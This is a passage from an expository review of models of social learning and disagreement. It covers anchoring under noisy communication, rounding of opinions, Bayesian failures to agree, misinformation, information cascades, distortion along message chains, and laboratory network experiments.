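where p₁ = m₁/(m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂) is the share of her own first opinion in her final one. E₁ is the accumulated error in what she learns of the other's first opinion:

E₁ = (ξ₁ + ξ₂)/m₂ − ξ₂.

Suppose both anchoring weights are 0.1 and the first opinions are again 1 and −1. Then p₁ is 0.526. Without errors, the two people settle at 0.053 and −0.053, which leaves a gap of about 0.105.

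With errors of 0.05 each, the accumulated error is 0.1/0.1 − 0.05 = 0.95, which is 19 times as large as either error. The errors build up because what each person says comes back to her through the other, picking up both errors each time, and weak anchoring removes only a little of them. Since the first person gives a weight of 0.474 to what she learns from the other, her final opinion rises by about 0.45. The other person's rises by the same amount, so they end at 0.50 and 0.40.

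The gap is still 0.105, because the errors push both people in the same direction. If one hears 0.05 too high and the other 0.05 too low, the errors cancel each time round the loop, and the gap grows only to 0.15.

Stronger anchoring limits the accumulated error but leaves people further apart:

| Anchoring weight of both people | Final gap | Shift in both opinions from errors of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
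| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.95 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit |

Two people who nearly agree may therefore both be far from the truth, and further from it than either was at the start.

### How strongly people would choose to anchor

Banerjee and Compte then let people choose their rules. Each person wants her final opinion to be as close as possible to the truth, measured by expected squared error. She picks one anchoring weight and one updating speed and uses them for many different questions. In equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing her own rule while the others keep theirs.

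If people hear each other's opinions without error, everyone chooses plain averaging. When two people's first opinions are equally reliable, each wants them to count equally in her own final opinion. If the other person anchors with weight m, she must therefore anchor with weight m/(1 + m), which is lower than m. Each wants to anchor a little less than the other, until neither anchors at all. People then also choose updating speeds that combine all the evidence perfectly, which averaging with given weights usually fails to do.

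With hearing errors, everyone anchors. Let ϖ be the variance of the errors and 1 the variance of a first opinion around the truth. What a person learns about the other's first opinion now contains an accumulated error with a variance of about 2ϖ/m². To allow for this, she should give her own first opinion about 1 + 2ϖ/m² times as much weight as the other's. If both people anchor with weight m, the ratio is actually 1/(1 − m), or about 1 + m. In equilibrium the two must match, so m is about 2ϖ/m², which gives

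m ≈ (2ϖ)^(1/3).

The anchoring weight is of the order of the cube root of the error variance in any fixed network, as long as the variance is small. If better communication cuts the error variance to a thousandth of what it was, people still anchor a tenth as strongly as before. Most of the remaining disagreement then comes from the anchoring, and very little comes directly from the errors.

The following figures for two people come from the exact equations. The typical error is a standard deviation, so 0.05 means that hearing errors are typically a twentieth as large as the errors in first opinions.

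| Typical hearing error | Weight people choose | Weight that would be best for both | Share of the first gap that remains at the chosen weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 13% |

People anchor less to their first opinions than would be best for the group. In any equilibrium, a small increase in anyone's anchoring weight would improve overall accuracy. Each person ignores that her weak anchoring adds to the errors accumulating in other people's opinions. She also ignores that her first opinion is useful to them, while most of the rest of what she passes on is already in their own opinions. Even two people with the same goal would therefore do better if they anchored more, and so disagreed more. For two people, the best weight is of the order of the fourth root of the error variance, which is many times larger than the weight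 they choose when errors are very small.

People probably don't solve these equations, but Banerjee and Compte suggest that they could find good rules by trial and error. One of the paper's results doesn't require an equilibrium. Whatever others do, anyone whose anchoring weight is below ϖ/(1 + ϖ), which always includes plain averagers, would do better to raise it to that level.

Anchoring also protects against other disturbances. If people mishear each other by a new random amount each round, the variance of their opinions grows without limit under plain averaging but stays finite if someone anchors. People can reduce it further by updating slowly. If some people speak less often than others, final opinions change under plain averaging but not under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. If people see only which of two products others choose, a small shared misreading of those choices can lead plain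 averagers to the same final opinion whatever the truth is. Bayesian learners can be just as sensitive to small misunderstandings.

Noise, which eventually dissolves the camps under bounded confidence, thus gives people here a reason to keep disagreeing.

The argument depends on limiting people to rules that use the same weights in every round, so they cannot learn to discount later reports. With two people, a better rule would be for one to combine the first report she hears with her own opinion and then stop listening, while the other follows her. Both would end up with nearly all the evidence and very little accumulated error. Banerjee and Compte object that people in larger networks would need to know their roles, and that such rules fail if messages arrive in an unexpected order. They also concede that holding on to a first opinion makes no sense if the truth changes, although people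 could then anchor to a private opinion that they update from time to time.

### Two clusters with little contact

With more than two people, weak anchoring can produce too much disagreement in one place and too little in another. Banerjee and Compte want to describe two dense clusters joined by a single link, roughly like American Republicans and Democrats. They model each cluster as a star, in which everyone listens to one central person, who averages everyone's opinions without anchoring. The model has no links between the two stars, but the result also holds if such links are a vanishingly small share of all links.

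First opinions in both clusters are centred on the truth, so the averages of large clusters start almost equal. The central person's hearing error then spreads to everybody in her cluster and comes back to her, and the cluster's average drifts until anchoring stops it. The other cluster drifts by a different amount, perhaps in the opposite direction. With hearing errors of 0.01, the typical differences between final opinions are as follows.

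| Anchoring weight | Between two people in the same cluster | Between the averages of the two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The less weight people give their first opinions, the more they agree with their own cluster and the further apart the clusters are. The best weight, near 0.1 here, makes the differences within clusters about equal to the differences between them. Homophily alone cannot create a gap between groups that start with the same average opinion, but segregation and mishearing together can, even without hostility between the groups.

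The gap depends on the clusters being almost completely separate. If each central person gives 1 percent of her attention to the other cluster's average, the gap in the last row falls from 0.69 to 0.35, and with 5 percent it falls to 0.12. Real parties probably have more contact than that, although their members may also share a slant, which would make the errors larger. Banerjee and Compte add that people who use one anchoring weight for every issue will anchor too little on issues where their friends all mishear in the same way. Those issues should show unusually strong agreement within groups and unusually wide gaps between them.

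### Rounding off opinions

Anchoring isn't the only way to make averaging less fragile. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Granular DeGroot Dynamics*, start from the fact that one stubborn agent in a finite connected network of plain averagers eventually brings everyone to her own opinion. They propose that people hold only rounded opinions, such as whole percentages. In each round, a person

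1. rounds every opinion she hears to the nearest step on the scale;
2. averages the rounded opinions;
3. rounds the average to the nearest step and adopts it.

If a number is exactly halfway between two steps, she picks the one closer to her current opinion.

The first rounding removes any mishearing smaller than half a step, so such errors can't accumulate. The last rounding limits how far a stubborn agent's influence spreads. Suppose opinions are whole percentages, and someone at 50 percent has eight contacts, seven at 50 and one whom a stubborn agent has pulled down to 47. The average is 49.6, which she rounds back to 50, so the influence doesn't spread through her. In a simulation on a grid of 100 by 100 people, one stubborn agent at 0 influenced only the people nearby when opinions were whole percentages, while under plain averaging the agent's influence had no limit.

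Amir and colleagues prove that, with fine enough steps, all but a limited number of people end up close to the truth with high probability, even with a few stubborn or malicious agents. Finer steps let people get closer to the truth but also let each stubborn agent influence people further away. In a first version, *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, people instead kept their earlier opinion unless their contacts' average differed from it by more than a certain amount. This has a similar effect because small influences again die out.

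The proof requires that nobody has more than a fixed number of contacts, and that the number of people within r steps of anyone grows much more slowly than exponentially in r. A grid meets the second condition, but a network in which each further step reaches ten times as many people does not.

Rounding can also keep segregated groups apart. If everyone within each group agrees, the groups' opinions don't change as long as the share of contacts outside the group, multiplied by the gap between their opinions, is at most half a rounding step. With 10 percent of contacts outside the group and opinions rounded to the nearest 0.1, a gap of 0.5 can last forever. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 reduces the largest lasting gap to 0.05, but if only 1 percent of contacts are outside, it is again 0.5. More segregation therefore allows a larger permanent gap, as it does with anchoring, but people only have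 to ignore small differences rather than remember their first opinions.

### Estimates without their precision

Averaging may also fail because people don't know how good the opinions they hear are. Akbarpour, Saberi and Shameli (2017), in *Information aggregation in overlapping generations and the emergence of experts*, study a society in which people from overlapping generations meet and share estimates over time. If people also share how precise their estimates are, they can give more weight to the more precise ones. If they share only the estimates, no weighted-average rule leads any fraction of the society to the truth, even if the weights depend on whom people meet and in what order.

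Suppose someone whose estimate combines 99 equally good signals meets a newcomer who has one. Weighting their estimates by precision gives a combined estimate with 1/100 of the variance of a single signal, whereas weighting them equally gives one with about 1/4. Equal weighting therefore loses most of the information the better-informed person had.

Banerjee and Compte, by contrast, find that in their setting people do not need to know how precise others' first opinions are, provided that they hear one another without error. Each person knows the precision of her own first opinion and only has to update at a speed proportional to its variance, with a factor that depends on her position in the network. Under plain averaging, people who update more slowly have more influence, so this rule makes everyone's influence proportional to her precision. If two people's first opinions have variances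 of 1 and 4, the second should move four times as fast. The consensus then gives their first opinions weights of 4/5 and 1/5, which is the best possible combination.

The results differ because this solution takes time and requires the same people to keep talking. A well-informed person gains influence by staying near her opinion for many rounds while others move towards it. In a society with overlapping generations, new people keep arriving, and a listener has to decide how much weight to give an estimate without having seen how the person who holds it responds to others. She can't make up for this by changing her own opinion faster or slower, because she lacks information about the other person.

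## The view that even perfect reasoners need not agree

Better reasoning might not end the disagreement in Banerjee and Compte's model, where people mishear one another and follow simple rules. Bayesian learners usually come to agree, but they can fail to if they are slightly unsure how their evidence came about, even with an endless supply of it.

### Why endless evidence should settle a question

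Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and everyone sees the same series of signals, each either a or b. If A is right, 60 percent of the signals are a, and if B is right, only 40 percent are. Each a therefore multiplies a Bayesian's odds on A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each b divides them by 1.5. A sceptic initially gives A a 1 percent chance, and a believer gives it 99 percent. After 100 signals, of which 60 are a, the 20 extra a's have multiplied both people's odds on A by about 3,300. The sceptic now gives A a 97 percent chance, and the believer gives it more than 99.99 percent.

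Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace the general principle to the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1954 that Bayesians eventually learn the truth if they give it some probability at the start and their signals are informative. Under these conditions, two people who see the same signals must end up agreeing. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result, that if two people agree on which events are impossible, their predictions of future signals converge. Their beliefs about the truth need not converge, because both can expect 60 percent of future signals to be *a* and still disagree about whether that is evidence for A.

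### Slight doubts about what the evidence means

In the example, both people know exactly how often each signal occurs under each answer. If 80 percent of the signals were a, a share that neither answer predicts, they would attribute the mismatch to chance rather than question what they know, and they would become certain of A even faster.

Acemoglu and colleagues find this implausible. A university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work will be impressed by a candidate with three papers in it, and more impressed by five. If the candidate has 2,000, she will start to doubt what she heard about the journal.

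They therefore let people give at least a little probability to every possible frequency of signals. In the long run everyone knows the actual frequency ρ, and a person's odds on A are

(her starting odds) × f_A(ρ)/f_B(ρ),

where f_A(ρ) is the probability density she gave to that frequency if A is right, and f_B(ρ) the density if B is right.

The following numbers fit their main example. The first person starts by giving A a probability of 33 percent, and the second 67 percent. The first is almost sure that the share of signals that are *a* will be within half a percentage point of 70 percent if A is right, and of 30 percent if B is right. The second expects 72 and 28 percent instead, with the same precision. Each also allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the signals are uninformative, in which case any share is equally likely.

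| Long-run share of a signals | First person's belief in A | Second person's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 33% | above 99.99% |
| 70% | above 99.99% | 67% |
| 30% | near 0 | 67% |
| 28% | 33% | near 0 |
| Anything well away from these | 33% | 67% |

Whatever the signals are, the two people end up at least 33 points apart. Each is 99.9 percent sure of learning the truth, and equally sure that the other will decide the signals are worthless. The gap remains even if the 1-in-1,000 chance, the width of the ranges and the distance between them all shrink towards zero, as long as the ranges don't overlap.

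Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every model with known frequencies has small variations like this one. When doubts are small enough, each person is still nearly certain of finding the truth, so learning is robust. Agreement is fragile because it also requires each person to be nearly certain that the other will find the truth.

The disagreement takes a long time to appear. If 70 percent of the signals are a, both people are more than 99.9 percent sure of A after 100 signals, because it is hard to distinguish 70 percent from 72 in a small sample. The second person needs roughly 16,000 signals before she gives up her theory of the signals and her confidence in A falls back to 67 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that near-agreement can last arbitrarily long before beliefs separate, if the doubts are small enough. Few public questions produce 16,000 comparable pieces of evidence,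 so in real disputes the result matters mainly where people have large doubts about the evidence, since these take effect sooner.

### Why the tails matter

The result in that example depends heavily on the sharp edges of the ranges. To see what happens without them, Acemoglu and colleagues study cases where the probability a person assigns to a frequency falls smoothly with its distance from the one they expect.

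Suppose the first person expects 80 percent of signals to be *a* if A is right and 20 percent if B is, while the second expects 60 and 40 percent. Both start at even odds. A is right, and the share of *a* signals turns out to be 80 percent. The first person becomes certain of A. The second has to judge whether a share of 80 percent is more likely when the expected share is 60 percent or when it is 40 percent, which is twice as far from 80.

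If the probability density falls with the square of the distance, the larger miss is a quarter as likely as the smaller one, and she ends up only 80 percent sure of A. Smaller doubts make both misses rarer by the same factor, so she stays at 80 percent. If her doubts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the misses are four and eight standard deviations, so the smaller one is about 26 billion times as likely and she agrees with the first person. Smaller doubts would make her even more certain.

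Disagreement can last if the tails of the distribution are fat, falling off like a power of the distance, but it disappears if they are thin, falling off exponentially or faster. Fat tails are natural for people who are unsure of their own model. For example, someone who believes in a normal distribution but doesn't know its variance in effect holds a t-distribution, which has fat tails.

With smooth doubts of this kind, how much people disagree depends on how much their expectations of the evidence differ. If they expected 71 and 69 percent instead of 80 and 60, and the share turned out to be 71 percent, they would end up a quarter of a percentage point apart.

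### Public evidence that drives people apart

Two Bayesians can also change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that no public signal can move two people's beliefs apart on a single question with a finite range of ordered answers, if moving apart means that one person's whole distribution of belief shifts down and the other's shifts up. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that it can happen on two questions at once.

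In Danenberg's example the questions are which economic policy and which immigration policy is best, and each has a liberal and a conservative answer.

| | Liberal answer right on both | Each mixed case | Conservative answer right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, before | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Conservative, before | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Liberal, after | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Conservative, after | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

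The two then receive evidence that the issues go together, so one side must be right about both, but the evidence doesn't indicate which side. The liberal's confidence in the liberal answer rises from 62.5 to 75 percent on each issue, while the conservative's confidence in that answer falls from 37.5 to 25 percent. The gap between them doubles on both issues, and more evidence of the same kind will never close it.

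Disagreement between perfect reasoners can last only if the evidence never distinguishes the truth from some other possibility. For two yes-or-no questions, Danenberg finds that essentially the only evidence that permanently polarizes people on both is evidence that the same side is right on both. Even then, the two groups' beliefs move together in one respect. Both groups double the probability that conservatives are right on both issues, one from 1/8 to 1/4 and the other from 3/8 to 3/4. Danenberg proves that beliefs must always move together on some combination of issues. Surveys usually ask about one issue at a time, so they would miss this. If people were found to diverge on every combination of issues, Bayesian updating would be a much less plausible explanation.

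### Knowing that some of the news is false

People can doubt evidence because they know that some of it is deliberate misinformation. *Learning in a Post-Truth World* (Mostagir and Siderius, 2022) compares Bayesians with naive averagers in this situation. People in the model try to learn whether a left-leaning or a right-leaning idea is correct. Each person receives one message and then sees everyone's beliefs. A quarter of the messages are misinformation, and the rest are right 60 percent of the time. People know these figures but not how much of the misinformation comes from each side, and they consider every split equally likely.

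If the left-leaning idea is correct and 64 percent of the misinformation supports the right, then 54 percent of all messages favour the left (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.36). The share would also be 54 percent if the right-leaning idea were correct and 96 percent of the misinformation supported the left (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.96). The Bayesians cannot tell from the messages which case is true, so they return to the beliefs they started with, and each side blames the other for most of the misinformation.

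Naive averagers in this model take their own message at face value and then average everyone's beliefs. Their shared belief in the right-leaning idea comes to 49.5 percent, so all of them choose correctly.

Over all possible splits of the misinformation, the Bayesian society fails 40 percent of the time and the naive one 20 percent. The naive averagers go wrong only when more than 80 percent of the misinformation supports the wrong side, because most messages are then misleading. The Bayesians start to fail at 60 percent, when the second story becomes possible. Neither society fails if misinformation makes up less than a sixth of the messages. Mostagir and Siderius prove that such a threshold exists more generally, with Bayesians doing better below it and worse above it.

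The comparison depends on what counts as failure. Mostagir and Siderius say that a society learns only if everyone chooses correctly. When the Bayesian society in this example fails, half its members still choose correctly, whereas everyone is wrong when the naive society fails. On average, 20 percent of choices are wrong in both societies, so naive averaging produces more agreement here without improving accuracy.

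The best people to inform also differ between the two societies. If the left-leaning idea is correct and an organiser can inform only a few people, she should choose right-leaning moderates in the naive society, because they change their beliefs most on hearing a message. In the Bayesian society, she should choose the people whose beliefs are furthest from the truth.

### Misjudging other people

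In the models above, people are unsure of something but not mistaken about it. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies people who are slightly wrong about one another's tastes. Everyone gets a private signal at the start, then repeatedly observes the choices of a few random others. People learn the truth if they know how tastes vary in the population, but an arbitrarily small mistake about tastes can make everyone certain of the same answer, whatever the truth is.

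For example, if people slightly underestimate how many others enjoy a product for its own sake, they will see more purchases than they expected. They attribute the excess to the product's quality and raise their estimate of it. That leads to more purchases, which again exceed what they expected, and so on. Small hearing errors cause a similar drift under plain averaging, but here each person reasons correctly from a slightly wrong premise.

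Frick and her co-authors find that learning is more vulnerable when there are more possible answers, so people are less likely to go wrong when choosing between two options than when estimating a value on a fine scale. Their result predicts that people will share an error rather than disagree. Two groups might drift to opposite ends of the scale, but only if they made different mistakes and mostly observed their own members.

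### How public news breaks a cascade

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that public evidence is much more effective against rational herds. In its basic example, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and each has a private signal and sees all earlier choices.

Suppose each signal is right 70 percent of the time. Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he copies her, and if it doesn't, he is indifferent and tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol should adopt too, even if her signal is against it. Her choice then reveals nothing about her signal, so the next person is in the same position. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own signals and no new information reaches those who come later.

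After two people adopt, the probability that adopting is right, given the choices so far, is 75 percent, and it is still 75 percent after a million adoptions. A single public report against adopting, no more reliable than one person's private signal, lowers it to 57 percent. The next person whose own signal is negative will then refuse, and from then on choices carry information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that even the possibility of a small amount of news can shift people away from the established choice.

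Two isolated groups of Bayesians in opposite cascades would therefore not stay in them for long if both regularly heard public news and knew how reliable it was. The news could come from a newspaper, a health agency or an AI system that everyone consults.

Naive herds are harder to overturn. The same public report would lower the confidence of the naive observer in Dasaratha and He's example only from 98 to 96 percent, and her successors will be even more confident. A herd that survives clear public news therefore suggests redundancy neglect, or distrust of the news, more than rational imitation.

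### Messages that pass through many people

Most people hear about a medical trial from somebody who heard about it from somebody else. Jackson and colleagues study a Bayesian learner who receives all her information this way. A claim, such as that avocados are good for one's cholesterol, is either true or false. Primary sources observe independent signals about it. Each signal then travels along a chain of people to the learner and may change at each step.

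Let u be the probability that a message saying "false" turns into "true" at a given step, and d the probability of the opposite change. Both are below one half. If a share s of messages say "true" before a step, the share afterwards is

s(1 − d) + (1 − s)u = u + Ms, where M = 1 − u − d.

Now compare a world where the claim is true with one where it is false. The u is the same in both, so each step multiplies the difference between the two shares by M. After T steps, counting the source's own observation as the first, the share of messages that say "true" is

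(u + dMᵀ)/(u + d) if the claim is true, and (u − uMᵀ)/(u + d) if it is false.

The difference between the two shares is Mᵀ. As the chain gets longer, both approach u/(u + d), which depends only on the errors and not on the claim.

Changes of this kind are common online. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of viral posts by Lada Adamic and co-authors. People reposted one of these posts more than 470,000 times, with a mutation rate of about 11 percent, which produced over 100,000 variants. Many of those changes presumably left the meaning intact, so "true" would become "false" less often than that.

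### Ten steps

If 10 percent of "true" messages and 10 percent of "false" messages flip at each step, M is 0.8 and M¹⁰ is about 0.107. After ten steps, 55 percent of messages read "true" if the claim is true, and 45 percent do if it is false. A learner who knows the error rates and has enough sources can easily tell the two cases apart.

If she doesn't know the error rates, she can't. Suppose that 55 percent of her messages say "true".

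| Errors towards "true" | Errors towards "false" | Share saying "true" if the claim is true | Share saying "true" if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 45% |
| 12.4% | 7.6% | 66% | 55% |
| 7.6% | 12.4% | 45% | 34% |

The claim may be true, with equal errors in both directions, or it may be false, with people slightly more inclined to exaggerate than to understate. A million more messages would let her measure the 55 percent share more precisely, but she still would not know which explanation is right.

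### How many sources, and how much certainty about the errors

Jackson and colleagues first work out how many sources a learner needs if she knows the error rates exactly. If each person passes on a message with probability r, the threshold is of the order of

1/(rᵀM²ᵀ).

As chains get longer, she learns the truth if the number of sources grows faster than this threshold, and learns nothing if it grows more slowly. On long chains with equal error rates and every message passed on, she is right about 84 percent of the time with exactly this many sources, and about 98 percent of the time with four times as many.

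The table shows the threshold when error rates are 10 percent and everyone passes on every message. The last column gives the error rates that would make a false claim look exactly like a true one, if those rates still total 20 percent.

| Steps | Accuracy of one message | Threshold number of sources | Rival error rates, towards "true" and towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 4 | none |
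| 5 | 66% | 9 | 19.7% and 0.3% |
| 10 | 55% | 87 | 12.4% and 7.6% |
| 20 | 50.6% | 7,500 | 10.23% and 9.77% |
| 30 | 50.06% | 650,000 | 10.02% and 9.98% |

At five steps, the rival explanation requires errors so lopsided that most people could rule them out, but at thirty steps it differs from the truth by 0.02 percentage points.

Their main result is that if the learner is uncertain about the ratio of the two error rates, and her uncertainty is spread smoothly over some range, her belief returns to its starting point as the chains get longer. This happens however many sources she has and however narrow the range is.

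Suppose the learner has unlimited sources and knows that the two error rates add up to 20 percent per step. She doesn't know the rate of errors towards "true", which is equally likely to be anywhere from 9.6 to 10.4 percent. At ten steps she always learns the answer, because no rate in that range makes a false claim look true. At twenty steps, the share of "true" messages fits both answers equally well 71 percent of the time, which leaves her belief unchanged. At thirty steps this happens 97 percent of the time.

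Whether a message arrives can also be informative. If people are more likely to pass on "true" than "false", as researchers are more likely to share significant results than insignificant ones, silence suggests that the claim is false. But in long chains, the number of messages that survive depends more on small changes in the error ratio than on whether the claim is true, so people who are uncertain about that ratio can't learn the truth this way either.

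A learner who knows how many steps each message has taken is better off, because she can estimate the errors by comparing messages that took ten steps with messages that took eleven. She might also estimate them from old claims whose truth later became known, but she would have to assume that people distort the new claim in the same way. If the chains are long, the match would have to be within a few hundredths of a point. Jackson and colleagues conclude that policy has to reduce the noise or teach people how much of it there is.

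### Disagreement by distance

A health scientist may be three steps away from the research on avocados, while a typical shopper is thirty steps away. If both have the same small uncertainty about errors, the scientist learns the truth and the shopper learns almost nothing. They disagree permanently, even though they started with the same prior and neither has made a mistake. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, people disagree because they started with different views of the signals.

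Even if the scientist tells the shopper the answer, Aumann's theorem requires them to agree only if their beliefs become common knowledge, and Jackson and colleagues point out that any noise in the conversation prevents this. Still, a shopper who can speak directly to the scientist is only one noisy step from someone who knows the answer, so in practice she should be able to learn a good deal.

The theory predicts that people near the sources will be confident and people far away will be undecided or still hold their priors. It doesn't predict two groups confident of opposite answers unless they start with different priors, as in Mostagir and Siderius's model. Distance would then explain why the evidence never changed their minds.

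### Who needs segregation

None of these explanations of disagreement requires segregation. In the models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Danenberg, everyone sees the same signals, and in Mostagir and Siderius's model, everyone sees everyone else's beliefs. In Jackson and colleagues' model, the number of steps between a person and the sources matters, regardless of who is in between. Segregation could add steps for a group that has no sources of its own, but this effect is probably small, because Golub and Jackson found that homophily barely changes distances in large networks unless ties between groups are extremely rare.

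Opposite cascades require a strong form of segregation. Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, show this in a model where Bayesians with different preferences each choose once, in order. Everyone wants to make the right choice between 0 and 1, but each person chooses 1 only if she thinks the probability that it is right is above her own threshold, t. Someone who strongly prefers 0 for other reasons might have a threshold of 0.8.

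Different thresholds make other people's choices harder to interpret. If a person with a threshold of 0.8 sees somebody with the same threshold choose 1, she knows that he was at least 80 percent sure. If his threshold was 0.2, the same choice shows only that he was at least 20 percent sure. Lobel and Sadler compare this to watching a lover of Japanese food choose a restaurant. An observer learns little about the quality of the cooking if the diner walks into a Japanese restaurant, and much more if he walks into an Italian one.

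Whether homophily helps depends on how many people each person observes. In a sparse network, where that number has a fixed limit, each observation has to be very informative, and Bayesian learning relies on people being able to improve on the choices they copy. Even slightly different preferences can prevent this, because a choice that was right for one person may be wrong for another. Homophily solves this problem if everyone who acts late enough can find a neighbour with almost the same preferences. People then learn about as well as they would if all preferences were identical.

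In a dense network, people see so many choices that one more from a similar person adds little. Varied preferences are useful here, because someone with an extreme threshold will sometimes follow her own signal when others would copy, and her choice then gives others new information. With enough variety, people learn the truth even if no private signal is very strong. Homophily reduces this variety. In the extreme case, people sort themselves by preference into two clusters with no contact, and each cluster can fall into a cascade and stop learning.

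A little two-way communication between the clusters is enough to undo this, so for rational learners in dense networks, the harm from homophily is as fragile as a cascade. But Dasaratha and He's naive groups can stay split despite such contact. The results differ partly because Lobel and Sadler's learners all know how the network formed, how preferences vary and how the two are related, so they can work out how much of what they see is repetition.

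### A crowd that shares too much

Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, simulated people who exchange the evidence itself instead of watching one another's choices. Each of 100 agents starts with one piece of evidence for A, which is true, or B, which is false, and knows how reliable it is. Most start with correct evidence, but some are unlucky. In each step,

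1. an agent meets another, with a higher chance of meeting someone of similar belief if homophily is strong;
2. the other agent passes on up to k of its best pieces of evidence, choosing pieces for A or B in proportion to its current belief;
3. the first agent updates by Bayes' rule.

This continues until no belief changes. An agent that is 80 percent sure of B and can pass on ten pieces will send about eight for B and two for A, if it has that many of each.

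With low homophily and a high k, all the evidence spreads through the crowd and everyone converges on A. With high homophily and a high k, the crowd splits into two camps near opposite ends of the scale. Agents whose early evidence happened to favor B mostly meet others like them, and a high k lets them exchange a lot of evidence for B before they hear much for A. With a low k, the crowd does moderately well at any level of homophily.

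Over 70,000 runs, Stein and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement in beliefs that agents achieved. On average, homophily lowered this share (standardised effect −0.34) and a larger k raised it (0.22). The two also interacted (−0.16), so a larger k helped less as homophily increased and could do harm when homophily was strong. Agents who started out wrong lost most from homophily. The findings mostly held when agents could broadcast to many others at once, when they shared only evidence for their own side, and when they tended to reject evidence from another group. The crowd usually learned something even in the worst conditions.

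Stein and colleagues conclude that platforms should consider limiting how much information people can exchange. The simulation supports such limits only for crowds with strong homophily. Lowering homophily would do more good, since the crowd learned best when agents met at random and shared freely.

The agents are also not perfect reasoners in the full sense. They apply Bayes' rule to the evidence they hold, but don't account for how it reached them. Someone who believed B, and knew that she mostly met people who agreed with her and that they mostly passed on evidence for B, would expect to see a lot of such evidence even if A were true, and would discount it. The split needs both homophily and this oversight. The oversight is similar to redundancy neglect, except that the evidence is selected rather than repeated.

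## How people update in network experiments

The explanations so far assume different rules for how people respond to one another. Laboratory experiments let researchers see which rule people follow. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025), in *Experimenting with Networks*, point out that experimenters in the lab can choose the network, control what each person knows and keep the network fixed for many rounds. In the field, researchers often don't know who listens to whom, and people tend to pick friends who already behave as they do.

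Most of these experiments use a version of the same game. The experimenter picks one of two bags at random, one with mostly yellow balls and the other with mostly blue. Each player privately sees one ball from the chosen bag and guesses which bag it is. In every later round she sees what her contacts guessed and guesses again, and she is paid for being right. As in the models of averaging, no new evidence arrives after the start.

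### How averaging can get stuck

Players usually see one another's guesses but not how confident anyone is, so researchers test a coarser form of naive averaging, the majority rule. Under this rule, each player counts her own last guess and those of her contacts, and adopts the answer with more votes. In a tie, she keeps her last guess.

When people average opinions on a fine scale, two groups with 60 percent of their contacts inside the group almost agree after three rounds, but they may never agree under the majority rule, where each person adopts the most common answer among her contacts and herself. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, call a set of people a clan if every member has at least as many contacts inside the set as outside it. Suppose a member has three contacts inside her clan and two outside, and the whole clan says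 "blue" while both outsiders say "yellow". Blue has four of the six votes, including her own. Every other member also sees a majority for blue, so the clan never changes its answer, even if it is wrong.

Rounding opinions can keep groups apart for the same reason, and a yes-or-no guess is the coarsest possible rounding. Players in this game could therefore keep disagreeing even if they average naively, although averaging on a fine scale would have ended their disagreement.

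Clans seem to be common in real networks. Chandrasekhar and his co-authors simulated the majority rule on the networks of 75 Indian villages, with first signals that were right 60 percent of the time. On average, 20 to 25 percent of households got stuck on the wrong answer.

### Villagers and students

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then ran the game with 665 people from villages in Karnataka, India, in 2011, and with 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017. Groups of seven played on three networks, and everyone had a map of the network. A player's ball matched the bag with a probability of 5/7. After each round the game ended or continued at random, and it lasted six rounds on average. In India, a villager who guessed right earned just under a day's wage in total.

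The researchers chose networks on which Bayesians and majority followers would often act differently. For example, a player might have a contact who sees everyone she sees and others too. If all players are Bayesian and know it, she should usually copy that contact, and the contact should ignore her guesses after the first round because they contain nothing new.

| | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
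|---|---|---|
| Clans that stayed with a wrong answer when Bayesians would have changed it | 95% | 30% |
| Failed to copy a better-informed contact | 83% | 55% |
| Responded to a contact who had nothing new to tell them | 93% | 61% |
| Estimated share of Bayesians | 10% | 50% |

The estimates in the last row come from a model in which each player is either a majority follower or a Bayesian who knows that some of the others may not be Bayesian. They are imprecise, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers may have included no Bayesians. The first row shows the contrast between the two populations more clearly. Education is an obvious explanation, but the two groups differed in many other ways.

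In the model, Bayesians also assume that nobody makes mistakes. But about 13 percent of second-round guesses went against the majority of the guesses a player had seen, including her own, although under both rules she should have followed that majority. By the fourth round, 58 percent of sessions had reached a point that is impossible under the Bayesian model. A sensible player who suspected her contact of carelessness might not copy him, and in the test this would count as evidence that she was not Bayesian. Chandrasekhar and his co-authors could not allow for such suspicion because the calculation for seven players would, by their estimate, take about 377 million years.

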